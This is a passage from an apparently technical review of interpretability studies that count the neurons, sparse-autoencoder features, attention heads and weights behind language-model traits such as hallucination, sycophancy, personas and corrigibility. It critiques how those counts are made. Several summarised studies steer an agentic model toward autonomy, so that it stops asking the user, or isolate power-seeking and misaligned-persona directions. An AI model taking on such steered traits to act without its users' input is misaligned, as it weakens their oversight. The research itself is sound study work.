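| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected one | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
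| Average Jaccard index between five searches on resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top under an L2 penalty | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a closely correlated partner that the probe left out. Cavus and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner, so it is hard to tell whether 19 is unusually high. Some of the correlation comes from the score, CETT, which divides by the size of the layer's output. When that output is small, the scores of all neurons in the layer rise together. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unshared, so many of these partners are not close to being copies.

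**Stability.** Two sets of ten neurons with a Jaccard index of 0.47 share six or seven. That is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of ten out of 348,160 neurons would share even one neuron only about once in 3,500 tries. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found almost the same average, 0.467, when they refitted probes with different random seeds on five other models. They took this as a sign that the neurons reflect a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat such a value as a warning. Both readings are reasonable, because a real signal need not belong to a unique set of neurons.

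When two neurons are identical, an L1 penalty does not determine which one a probe selects, while an L2 penalty splits the weight between them. When they are nearly identical, a tiny difference determines which one the L1 probe selects. If neuron B's activation is always 1.02 times neuron A's, a weight of 0.98 on B gives the same signal as a weight of 1 on A, so the L1 probe selects B alone. The L2 probe keeps both, with weights of 0.49 on A and 0.50 on B. In a real model, small differences in noise between neurons can also determine which one the L1 probe selects, and resampling the data can easily reverse those differences.

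The L2 ranking is also distorted. If ten neurons carry the same signal, each gets about a tenth of the weight, so a less informative neuron that is not strongly correlated with any others can outrank them all. The low agreement in the table is therefore evidence that the neurons are correlated, not that the L1 probe chose uninformative ones.

In one example of this instability, Nguyen found that the neuron with the largest weight in the probe dropped out when the L1 penalty was loosened. A looser penalty normally lets more neurons in, so this one had probably been a proxy for several others.

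In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) search for neurons behind invented references using a probe with an elastic-net penalty, a standard remedy for the loss of correlated neurons. The penalty combines L1 and L2, so it tends to keep correlated neurons together. They also use stability selection, which refits the probe on many subsamples and keeps the neurons it selects often. With an L1 penalty alone, two correlated neurons might each appear in half of the refits and both miss the cut-off.

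The neurons selected using different datasets overlap, but they are not one fixed set of hallucination neurons. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections share four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open selections share one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open selections share none. Four shared neurons are again far more than chance would produce, and one of them, in layer 16, was also in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ.

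### Do the selected neurons control the behaviour?

As a final check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero and measured accuracy on 500 questions. Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that zeroing the selected neurons has a larger effect than zeroing random neurons from the same layers.

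The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the significance test compares targeted suppression with the intact model, not with suppression of random neurons. The paper lists random baselines of 48.2% for Gemma and 50.4% for MedGemma. If these are accuracies after random neurons were suppressed in the same way, that suppression lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of targeted suppression. It changed MedGemma's accuracy by more than targeted suppression did, though in the other direction.

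Accuracy fell both when Cavus and colleagues switched off neurons linked to hallucination and when they doubled the neurons' activations, to 49.0% and 46.7%. Although one might expect suppression to raise accuracy, the drop could still fit Gao and colleagues' account, because the grading counts a refusal to answer as wrong. A less compliant model might say more often that it does not know, and so miss some questions it would have guessed correctly.

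Other attempts at control have had mixed results. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed H-neurons in three models and found that the hallucination rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. They call the neurons "diagnostic markers" rather than causal levers. Chen, Quan and colleagues found that suppressing the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-32B made its references more accurate, while suppressing random neurons did not.

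Even if disabling the selected units has a clearly larger effect than disabling random ones, this doesn't show what the selected units do. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes an experiment that disabled 200 SAE features to improve a model's judgement about when to refuse a question. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations beyond that of disabling random sets, but the model invented more answers instead of judging better. On questions about entities it knew, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

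### Units that take over when others are disabled

Unlike correlated neurons, which are active at the same time, a backup unit does little until another unit stops working. Suppose a trait's strength is $a + b$, where unit A contributes $a = 1$ and unit B makes up any shortfall, so that $b = \max(0,\ 1 - a)$. In the intact model, B contributes nothing. If an experimenter disables A, $b$ rises to 1 and the trait is as strong as before. Disabling B alone also changes nothing, so an experimenter who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

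The first three checks above cannot reveal B either. Its activation is always zero in the intact model, so it correlates with nothing and no probe will select it. To find such a unit, one has to disable the units already found and search again.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten models that accept both images and text for neurons that affect whether the model refuses harmful written requests. They held those neurons at their average activation on safe requests, then searched the altered model again, for three rounds in all. The first round found only 38 to 78% of the three-round total, depending on the model. The third round still found new neurons in every model, so even the totals are probably too low.

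A single search misses neurons that matter, but those found in later rounds may not all be backups. Each round tests only the highest-ranked candidates, so some neurons may have mattered from the start but gone untested until others left the list. To identify a backup, researchers would have to show that disabling the first neurons increased its effect.

### A sparse description of a widespread signal

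A trait has a sparse description if a few neurons are enough to predict it, and a sparse representation if the remaining neurons carry little information about it. A trait can have the first without the second, because many neurons can carry the same information. A successful L1 probe therefore shows only that a sparse description exists. To test for a sparse representation, one can remove the selected neurons and see whether a new probe trained on the rest can still predict the trait.

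Vankadaru and colleagues came close to this test when they probed random sets of neurons for medical hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on 500 random neurons from one layer had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.815 for a probe on all 14,336. The larger probe may have done worse because it could fit more noise. A random set of 500 contains on average fewer than two of the layer's 50 most predictive neurons, so the smaller probe did well with almost none of them. At least for prediction, the hallucination signal is therefore not sparsely represented, even though it has a sparse description.

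Two neurons with the same activations can add different vectors to the residual stream, so one may affect the answer while the other does not. Researchers could test this directly by suppressing the close partners that the L1 probe left out and comparing the effect with that of suppressing the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose an intervention of this kind but have not yet run it.

### Why a non-unique set can still be useful for detection

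A hallucination detector only has to classify new answers correctly, so it doesn't matter if other neurons would have worked equally well. Cavus and colleagues' own results support this defence. The probe they trained on NQ-Open uses none of the neurons selected for BioASQ, yet it had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Gao and colleagues' probes, trained on chat models, also worked on the base models those chat models were made from, so the probes can still work after at least some changes to the weights.

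A transferred probe may still need a new threshold. Cavus and colleagues' BioASQ probe ranked answers to the other two question sets somewhat better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.65. But at its original threshold, its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

Transfer also fails when the tasks differ more. Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes in six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Even errors within a single reference can be represented differently. Chen, Quan and colleagues trained a separate probe on the residual stream to detect errors in each field of a reference: author, title, venue, year and identifier. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others.

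In a few of Vaddi and Vaddi's cases, a probe transferred to another domain did much worse than guessing. One model's probe for errors about code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons are associated with errors in one domain and with correct answers in another. A simpler explanation may be that the probe detects which answer the model gave, since both tasks have only two possible answers. If most of the model's errors about code are "yes" answers, a probe can do well on code by detecting "yes", but it will then flag correct answers as errors on tasks where "yes" is usually correct.

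## How many sparse-autoencoder features make up a trait?

When several correlated neurons carry the same information, a search keeps some of them more or less by chance. Researchers built SAEs partly to avoid this problem. An SAE should give a property that a group of neurons jointly represents its own feature, so a trait might consist of only a handful of features. Published counts range from two features for refusal in a small model to more than 1,300 for a persona, but they depend heavily on the counting method.

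### Counting with a probe on features

Jia Qing Yap made the most detailed count for behavioural traits in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. It covers five traits that matter when a model works as an agent, using tools such as web search to carry out tasks: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, deference and "risk calibration", meaning here a readiness to try new approaches and tolerate uncertainty. The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

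1. Yap constructed 1,520 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt should bring out a trait strongly and the other should suppress it.
2. The model read each prompt, and Yap encoded the residual stream at the last token with nine TopK SAEs from different layers. For each trait, Yap kept the SAE whose features best separated the two kinds of prompt.
3. A probe with an L2 penalty then learned to predict the kind of prompt from the features. With $f_i$ for the feature activations on prompt $i$ and $y_i$ equal to 1 or 0, it minimises

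$$\sum_i (w\cdot f_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

4. Multiplying each feature's direction by its weight and adding up the results gives a steering vector, $v = W_{\text{dec}}\,w$.

The last step turns 16,384 weights into a vector with 2,048 coordinates, which Yap could add to the residual stream at any strength. Changing features inside the SAE would have been less reliable, because strengthening a feature has no effect if it stays outside the top $k$.

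The table shows how many features hold a given share of the probe's squared weight.

| Trait | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 147 | 228 | 315 |
| Deference | 70 | 216 | 340 | 453 |
| Persistence | 77 | 227 | 339 | 439 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 257 | 403 | 529 |
| Tool use | 113 | 316 | 462 | 595 |

Half the weight lies in less than 1% of the dictionary for every trait, and Yap calls all five directions extremely sparse.

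Much of this sparsity may come from features that were never active on the prompts. If a feature is zero on every prompt, a nonzero weight cannot improve the prediction and only adds to the penalty, so the best weight is exactly zero. Many features were probably inactive on every prompt because these SAEs allow at most 64 or 96 active features per token, Yap read only the last token, and most of the prompts for each trait came from ten templates.

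Suppose, as a rough example, that 800 of the 16,384 features were active on at least one prompt and that the probe gave them random Gaussian weights. By the earlier baseline calculation, about 100 features would then hold half of the squared weight and about 440 would hold 95%. Both figures fall within the ranges in the table, even though the only structure in this example is that most features are never active. Autonomy looks somewhat more concentrated than random weights would be. It needs 315 features for 95% of the squared weight and 48 for half, whereas Gaussian weights that needed 315 for 95% would need about 70 for half.

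Yap does not report how many features were active, so we can't tell how closely the real case resembles this one. Fitting the same probe to randomly shuffled labels would give a proper baseline. The L2 penalty also biases the count, but upwards, because it spreads weight across features that carry the same information.

### Five vectors that mostly changed one behaviour

Yap tested the vectors in 50 scenarios in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Adding twice the autonomy vector cut the average number of questions per scenario from 1.04 to 0.12 and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was large (Cohen's $d$ = 1.01).

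The other vectors were much less specific. The table gives Cohen's $d$ for each vector at the same multiplier, with a column for each behaviour that Yap scored except deference, whose score is the exact opposite of the autonomy score.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
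| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask less. The persistence vector even lowered persistence, and the deference vector lowered deference. Yap concludes that the five traits share one "agency axis", a disposition to act rather than ask, although the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, with no cosine above 0.09.

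Both halves of this conclusion need some caution. The vectors come from layers 15 to 23, and a cosine between vectors from different layers means little. Only the tool-use and risk-calibration vectors come from the same layer, and their cosine is −0.065. The autonomy score overstates autonomy because it counts a scenario as autonomous whenever the model asks no question, even if the model does nothing. With the autonomy vector multiplied by five, the model stopped calling tools altogether, which would count as perfect autonomy.

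Yap did not steer with random vectors of the same length, so it is possible that almost any vector that long would stop this model from asking. Better evidence for a shared effect is that the vectors for autonomy, tool use and deference all made the model take more actions of other kinds. But the kinds of action differed. With three times the tool-use vector, 88% of tool calls were web searches, while with twice the autonomy vector, nearly half ran code.

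### A trait that was easy to predict and hard to steer

Risk calibration and tool use can be compared more closely because Yap probed them with the same SAE at the same layer. The probes were almost equally accurate on new prompts, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the labels that a probe accounts for) of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for tool use. Risk calibration was more concentrated, with half the weight on 83 features, compared with 113 for tool use.

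But only the tool-use vector made the model act more. With the risk vector, the model asked fewer questions but mostly did nothing instead. In the condition that Yap reports, it made no tool call in 70% of scenarios. The risk vector raised the risk-taking score slightly, as the table shows, but the increase was not significant after correction for the 35 conditions tested.

Yap suggests that the risk direction accompanies cautious or bold behaviour without helping to produce it. The probe may also have learned something about the prompts, because its labels record which prompt the model was given, not how the model behaved. A probe trained on such labels can score well by detecting a request for boldness.

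Concentration doesn't predict which vectors steer well. Tool use has the least concentrated probe of the five traits, but its vector steers better than those for persistence or risk calibration. Yap suggests that autonomy may steer well because its signal is concentrated, which doesn't fit this result.

### Why an SAE misreads a trait direction

Yap built a direction out of features, but many researchers start with a direction, such as a persona vector, and want to find out which features it contains. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why researchers can't do this simply by feeding the vector to the SAE's encoder and reading off the active features. They used a direction for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B.

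The encoder adds a bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$, learned from ordinary activations. These are much longer vectors than a trait direction, which is the difference between two averages, so the bias largely determines the output when the input is a trait direction. Mayne and colleagues showed this by encoding a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The highest feature activation was 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and the two shared four of their five most active features.

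Lengthening the vector does not solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain components present on all text, and the encoder's bias compensates for them. For example, activations are usually strongly negative along the direction of the most active feature, and a bias of 86.2 brings the total back to about zero. Subtracting one average from another removes this common component, but the encoder still adds the 86.2.

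The encoder also cannot represent a negative amount of a feature, because it turns negative values into zero. A trait direction should include negative amounts, since some features are less active when the model shows the trait. Among the features active on prompts with or without corrigibility, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without it.

When the encoder drops a feature's negative coefficient, a positive coefficient can appear on a different feature. Mayne and colleagues found two features with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ whose cosine was −0.82. If the trait direction is $-d_1$, its projection onto $d_2$ is $+0.82$. The encoder then includes $d_2$ in the trait and omits $d_1$, although $d_2$ was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

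### Other ways to break a direction into features

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations for each prompt first and subtracting afterwards:

$$\Delta f = \text{mean}(f(x)\mid\text{trait}) - \text{mean}(f(x)\mid\text{no trait}).$$

The SAE then receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative, but reconstruction errors enter on both sides of the subtraction. Yap's probe avoids the same two problems because it also uses the features of real activations and allows negative weights.

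Another method, gradient pursuit, skips the encoder. It adds one dictionary direction at a time, choosing each so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the vector. Researchers tried this on a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A direction rebuilt from just two features suppressed refusals at least as well as the original, and one of the two was active mainly on apologies. The same two features ranked highest when the researchers encoded the prompts before subtracting. The test used only 100 harmful requests, and its results varied with the number of features allowed.

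Sycophancy was harder to reduce to a few features. The researchers had extracted the direction from multiple-choice questions, and a version rebuilt from three features used one for answers (some of them wrong), one that seemed to respond to repeated phrases, and one for the multiple-choice format. The rebuilt vector steered less well than the original, and in two Gemma models no small set of features reproduced the original's effect. Identifying the features is still useful because it shows that the sycophancy direction included the format of the questions along with the trait.

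We can also look for the single feature closest to a persona vector, but even a good match may leave most of the vector unexplained. Suppose the closest of 100,000 features had a cosine of 0.38 with the vector. That would be far above chance, since the best of 100,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically reach only about 0.07. But the feature would account for just $0.38^2$, or 14%, of the vector's squared length.

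*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on a collection of steering vectors, so they are no longer unusual inputs. Because the decoder has no bias, each rebuilt vector is just a weighted sum of dictionary directions, with no negative weights. However, the resulting parts describe what varies within that collection, and a different collection could yield different parts.

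Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, reported some of the smallest feature counts for personality traits. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and an SAE with 32,768 features. They ranked the features for each Big Five trait, then searched for the number of features and steering strength that best balanced personality against general ability. The best setting for extraversion used 13 features, nine to strengthen and four to suppress. Conscientiousness took 39, and openness took 25 to strengthen alone.

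Courtis and Hu's figures are weak evidence for their suggestion that the model encodes extraversion more compactly than openness. The initial search allowed no more than 25 features of each kind, and the count for openness is at that limit. Steering also hardly worked for openness. Human judges picked out the steered text in 98% of cases for conscientiousness but only 30% for openness. As with neurons, the count also depends on how hard one pushes each feature.

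The ranking may also have missed features because Courtis and Hu averaged the model's activations before encoding them. Suppose a ReLU feature receives an input of +10 on one prompt in ten and −10 on the rest. Its average activation is 1, but its average input is −8, so encoding the model's averaged activations gives zero for that feature and it drops off the list. Features that are active only in some situations are the most likely to be lost, and a trait that appears differently across situations may depend on many of them.

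### Features of the Assistant and its personas

A chat model usually speaks as a helpful assistant, but it can also play characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind these speakers in Gemma 3 4B, using SAEs with about 65,000 features at an early, a middle and a late layer. They collected 42,500 samples in which the model answered as the default Assistant, played one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy), or wrote a story.

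They read the features at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were active in too few samples, were about equally active for every speaker, or depended on the exact wording of the instructions. They then steered with each remaining feature and kept it only if a language model judged that it had a consistent effect. They sorted the features they kept into groups by effect, and the table includes three of these groups.

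| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at the chosen tokens | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Left after all the filters | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Present in the Assistant and all four personas | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Change the tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Add a theme, such as teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Bring out the Assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The personas share many features with the Assistant in early layers and fewer in later ones. At layer 9, each speaker has 53 to 58% of the selected features, but at layer 22 each has only 26 to 35%. The differences come mainly from features for tone and theme. By layer 17, for example, Poppy has features for childlike speech, and the robot has one for an analytical tone.

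Some features that bring out the Assistant come close to being whole traits on their own. Strengthening one of them makes the personas comfort users and validate their feelings, as the Assistant does, but does not affect characters in stories. This feature was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each persona, but in almost no stories. Another feature, mostly active in role-play and stories, makes the model write as a character rather than as an assistant describing one. It was active in only 4% of the Assistant's replies overall, but in 23% when the user expressed stress. In some of these replies, the Assistant became theatrical.

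These results show that strongly steering one feature can be enough to produce a trait-like behaviour. Danilov and colleagues steered at twice the feature's highest recorded activation. They also report that disabling a single feature rarely removed the behaviour, which they attribute to other features and tokens carrying the same information. So no single feature seems necessary, and the number that normally take part is still unknown.

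The number of features that survived also depends on how strict the filters were. Random directions passed the steering test 72% of the time at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22, so passing it is weak evidence about a feature. The kind of effect is more informative, since at least 69% of the successful random directions at each layer had effects too inconsistent to classify, compared with about a quarter of the selected features, and none of those random directions brought out the Assistant. Another filter removes features that are equally active in all six settings, so a trait that the model shows everywhere, even in stories, would not be counted.

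Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence each other and the output, give much larger counts. Murugan used them in *Persona Subgraphs* to study eight personas in Gemma 2 2B, and found between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features per persona, concentrated in layers 21 to 24. The average overlap between personas, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.213. Two sets of 1,000 features with that overlap would share about 350.

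The two studies are compatible. Murugan counted features across the whole model, so a property present at several layers can contribute several features. Danilov and colleagues counted separately at three layers and included only features that had a visible effect on their own, so they would have counted none of a thousand features with small effects. A persona is also broader than a trait, since it includes vocabulary and subject matter as well as manner.

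Attribution graphs for TopK SAEs can be inaccurate because changing one feature can push another out of the top $k$, which a simple gradient calculation misses. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that a graph predicts feature activations after an intervention far better if it selects the top $k$ again. It is still an open question whether this also leads to more faithful sets of features.

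### How the size of the dictionary changes the count

The number of features that make up a trait would depend on the SAE, even with a perfect method for finding them. A larger SAE often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three features in a larger SAE. One was active on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

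Splitting can occur even if the model represents nothing new, because SAE training rewards it. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) explains this with two properties, A and B, which might be agreement and flattery. An SAE can learn one feature for each, and when a reply has both properties, both features are active. It can also learn three features that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for the combination. The average numbers of active features are then

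$$P(A) + P(B) \quad\text{without splitting,}\qquad P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) \quad\text{with splitting.}$$

If each property is present in 20% of replies and both are present in 10%, splitting them into three features, one for each property alone and one for both together, lowers the average number of active features per reply from 0.4 to 0.3. An SAE trained to keep few features active will tend to learn this split if its dictionary has room. Sycophancy would then take three features instead of two, although the language model has not changed. *Interpretability as Compression* proposes choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description of the data, which favours splitting only if the two properties occur together often enough.

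Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary are new rather than split from existing ones. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries of three sizes trained on embeddings of astronomy papers. Some features recurred at every size, some split into narrower topics, and some of the new ones had no counterpart in the smaller dictionaries. A larger dictionary might therefore reveal a real part of a trait that a smaller one had left in the reconstruction error, but this can't be distinguished from splitting by counting features alone.

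Percentages are even less comparable across dictionaries than counts. Half the weight of Yap's autonomy probe lies in 48 of 16,384 features, or 0.3%. If a dictionary four times as large split each of those 48 features in two, the trait would look less sparse by count (96 features) but more sparse by percentage (0.15%).

Danilov and colleagues allowed for splitting when they set their filters. If an SAE divides one property among 2.5 features on average, each will be active in about $1/2.5$, or 40%, of the samples where the property is present. They therefore required a feature to be active in 40% of samples at the tokens between turns. They had not measured splitting in their own SAEs and took the figure of 2.5 from work on other SAEs, so a different estimate would have changed their totals.

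*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether some dictionary size gives the true set of parts. A second SAE, trained on the dictionary directions of the first, breaks the first SAE's features down into sparse combinations of other directions. If features themselves have parts, the number of features in a trait depends on how finely one breaks the features down.

### Are neurons just as sparse?

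Researchers have accepted these complications because they expected neurons to be much worse. In an influential comparison, explaining a behaviour took far more neurons than SAE features. Arora and colleagues argue that this comparison was unfair to neurons because its neuron baseline used the entries of the MLP layer's output, which are coordinates along the axes of the residual stream. The actual neuron activations are the values that $W_{\text{out}}$ mixes to produce that output.

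Using the actual neurons made the sets about 100 times smaller on the grammar task described earlier. The neurons were still less sparse than SAE features when Arora and colleagues ranked the units with integrated gradients, but just as sparse when they switched to RelP. The SAEs in this comparison had dictionaries eight times as wide as the residual stream.

If this holds for traits, sparsity alone is no reason to prefer SAE features, and neurons have some advantages. They are part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error, and their number does not depend on the choice of dictionary. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, the SAE's error could count as one of the units, so some of the SAE-based sets may include a part that nobody can interpret. They recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with neurons.

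Their experiments do not show that the same holds for traits, which affect whole answers rather than the form of one verb. An equally small set is also not necessarily as easy to understand. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues then hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most similar questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

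Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. SAE features may be worth the effort if they are easier to label, or if they reveal traits that nobody thought to look for, such as the "misaligned persona" features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For a trait that already has a name, a fair test would count neurons and SAE features in the same model, using the same measure of behaviour and ranking method for both. None of the trait studies above made that comparison.

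## Which attention heads and weights does a trait depend on, and can training change that?

Counts of the heads or weights behind a trait differ even more than counts of neurons. One team controlled six personas through three attention heads. Two other teams cut models down to the parts a persona needs, and the versions that still worked typically kept between 40 and 75% of the weights or neurons. These results are compatible because steering tests how few units can shift a trait in an otherwise intact model, while cutting a model down tests how much must remain for it to write in character at all.

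### How three heads stood out

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). They narrowed the search in three steps.

1. They extracted a vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer, and compared the vectors from different layers. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant.
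2. They steered the output of each layer in turn. Only that attention layer raised the trait substantially. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, where layer 19 worked best.
3. They scored the heads within the layer. Let $v_i$ be head $i$'s contribution to the persona vector of the layer's output, so that the whole vector is $v = \sum_i v_i$. The head's score is

$$s_i = v_i \cdot v, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_i s_i = \lVert v\rVert_2^2.$$

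A score is therefore the head's share of the vector's squared length, and it is negative for a head that pushes in the opposite direction. In each model, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas, out of 784 heads in Qwen and 1,024 in Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. The name fits because the personas share these heads and differ in the vectors that pass through them.

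To test whether such heads are necessary, the team prompted Qwen to take on a persona and set the highest-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19. The trait score fell sharply, while coherence and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. Because the test covered heads in three layers, it doesn't show that the model needs only the three heads in layer 20. The neuron edits for personality described earlier had no comparable test of necessity.

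### A better place to steer, or a better vector?

Strong steering makes a model incoherent, so Izawa and colleagues compared methods by the trait score each can reach while coherence stays at 80 or more out of 100. The table averages their results over the six personas and uses the more conservative of their two versions of this measure. For suppression, a higher score means less of the trait.

| Where the vector is added | Qwen, adding the trait | Llama, adding | Qwen, suppressing | Llama, suppressing |
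|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP layer | 24 | 25 | 72 | 49 |
| Stream after the attention layer | 29 | 31 | 79 | 63 |
| Output of the attention layer | 31 | 25 | 76 | 71 |
| Three heads | 39 | 36 | 88 | 92 |

For hallucination in Qwen, the last row uses three heads from layer 19 instead of the usual three.

Steering the heads suppressed every persona best in both models. Its advantage in adding traits was uneven. Humour in Qwen scored 12 with steering after the attention layer and 41 with steering the heads, but passion scored at least 90 with every method in the table, and evil never scored above 6 in either model. The coherence judge also complicates the comparison. Its instructions reserve full marks for answers without hallucinations, so the hallucinating persona necessarily loses marks. One humorous answer that Izawa and colleagues print scored only 78 for coherence without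 steering.

They explain the advantage by the place of the intervention. In their view, the stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so steering there amplifies noise, while steering the heads acts at the source. But the place is the same in three of the four rows. The layer's output matrix is linear, so adding a fixed vector to the outputs of three heads adds

$$\alpha\,(v_a + v_b + v_c)$$

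to the stream just after the attention layer, at every token of the answer. Steering the layer's whole output adds $\alpha v$ at exactly that point, and steering the stream there adds $\alpha$ times the stream's own persona vector. The three methods differ only in which vector they add. One could compute the heads' vector once, add it to the stream and get the same text.

The result still suggests that a persona vector from the residual stream contains a good deal besides the persona, and that keeping only the part that comes from a few attention heads removes some of this extra content. But when the team amplified harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage to general knowledge and instruction following than using the cleaner vector.

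Localisation was also weaker in two larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, six attention layers could each raise a trait strongly, and the persona vectors changed direction sharply at several layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three layers could do so, and the most effective one depended on the trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a function over more layers. But these two models also differ in architecture from the smaller ones, so size may not be the reason.

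### Personality as a mask over the weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, give each persona a mask over individual weights, with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. Applying a mask changes the model's personality without any training or prompt.

They run the model on a small calibration set of text that fits the persona, 128 sentences in the standard setting, and record the average size of each activation. The weight $w_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, then gets the score

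$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}|\cdot \text{mean}\,|h_j|,$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of input $j$. For each output they keep the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 40%. This is a standard pruning method called Wanda, applied to persona text. They also use a variant based on another method, SparseGPT.

Most of their tests use the Myers–Briggs scheme, which sorts people into 16 types by four pairs of opposites. Psychologists do not regard it as a sound measure of personality, but it supplies clear opposites. In Llama 2 13B, the masks for opposite poles were almost identical:

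| Pair of poles | Mask entries that differ |
|---|---|
| Introversion and extraversion | 1.34% |
| Feeling and thinking | 1.08% |
| Judging and perceiving | 0.76% |
| Intuition and sensing | 0.75% |

The scoring rule makes small differences between the two masks likely. Since $|w_{ij}|$ is the same for both poles, only weights with scores near the cut-off can be in one mask but not the other. Suppose the cut-off is 1.00 and a weight of 0.5 has an average input of 2.02 on introverted text and 1.98 on extraverted text. Its scores are 1.01 and 0.99, so only the introvert mask keeps it. Both masks would keep a weight of 1.0 with the same inputs. Even one per cent of a 13-billion-parameter model is 130 million weights. Some of the difference must come from sampling, since two sets of 128 sentences from the same persona would not give identical masks. Ye and colleagues don't report how much such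 masks differ.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with these figures. They chose power-seeking and wealth-seeking as similar traits, but the ordinary masks for the two had a Jaccard index of 0.40 with Wanda and 0.24 with SparseGPT. Two masks that each keep 40% of the weights and differ in 1.34% of their entries would have an index of 0.97, while two random masks of that size would have an index of 0.25. So these similar traits appear to have far more different masks than introversion and extraversion do. The calibration texts may be the cause, because the data for power-seeking and wealth-seeking come from a different dataset.

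Ye and colleagues built contrastive masks to separate opposite poles further. The score now depends on the difference in a unit's average activation between the two poles, divided by its spread. The method then excludes weights chosen for one pole from the other pole's mask, so the lack of overlap between the masks is not a finding about the model.

### What the masks changed and what they cost

The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama 3 8B chose the intended answer. Each question has one answer that fits the trait and one that opposes it. For the masks, I report the better of the Wanda and SparseGPT variants.

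| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|
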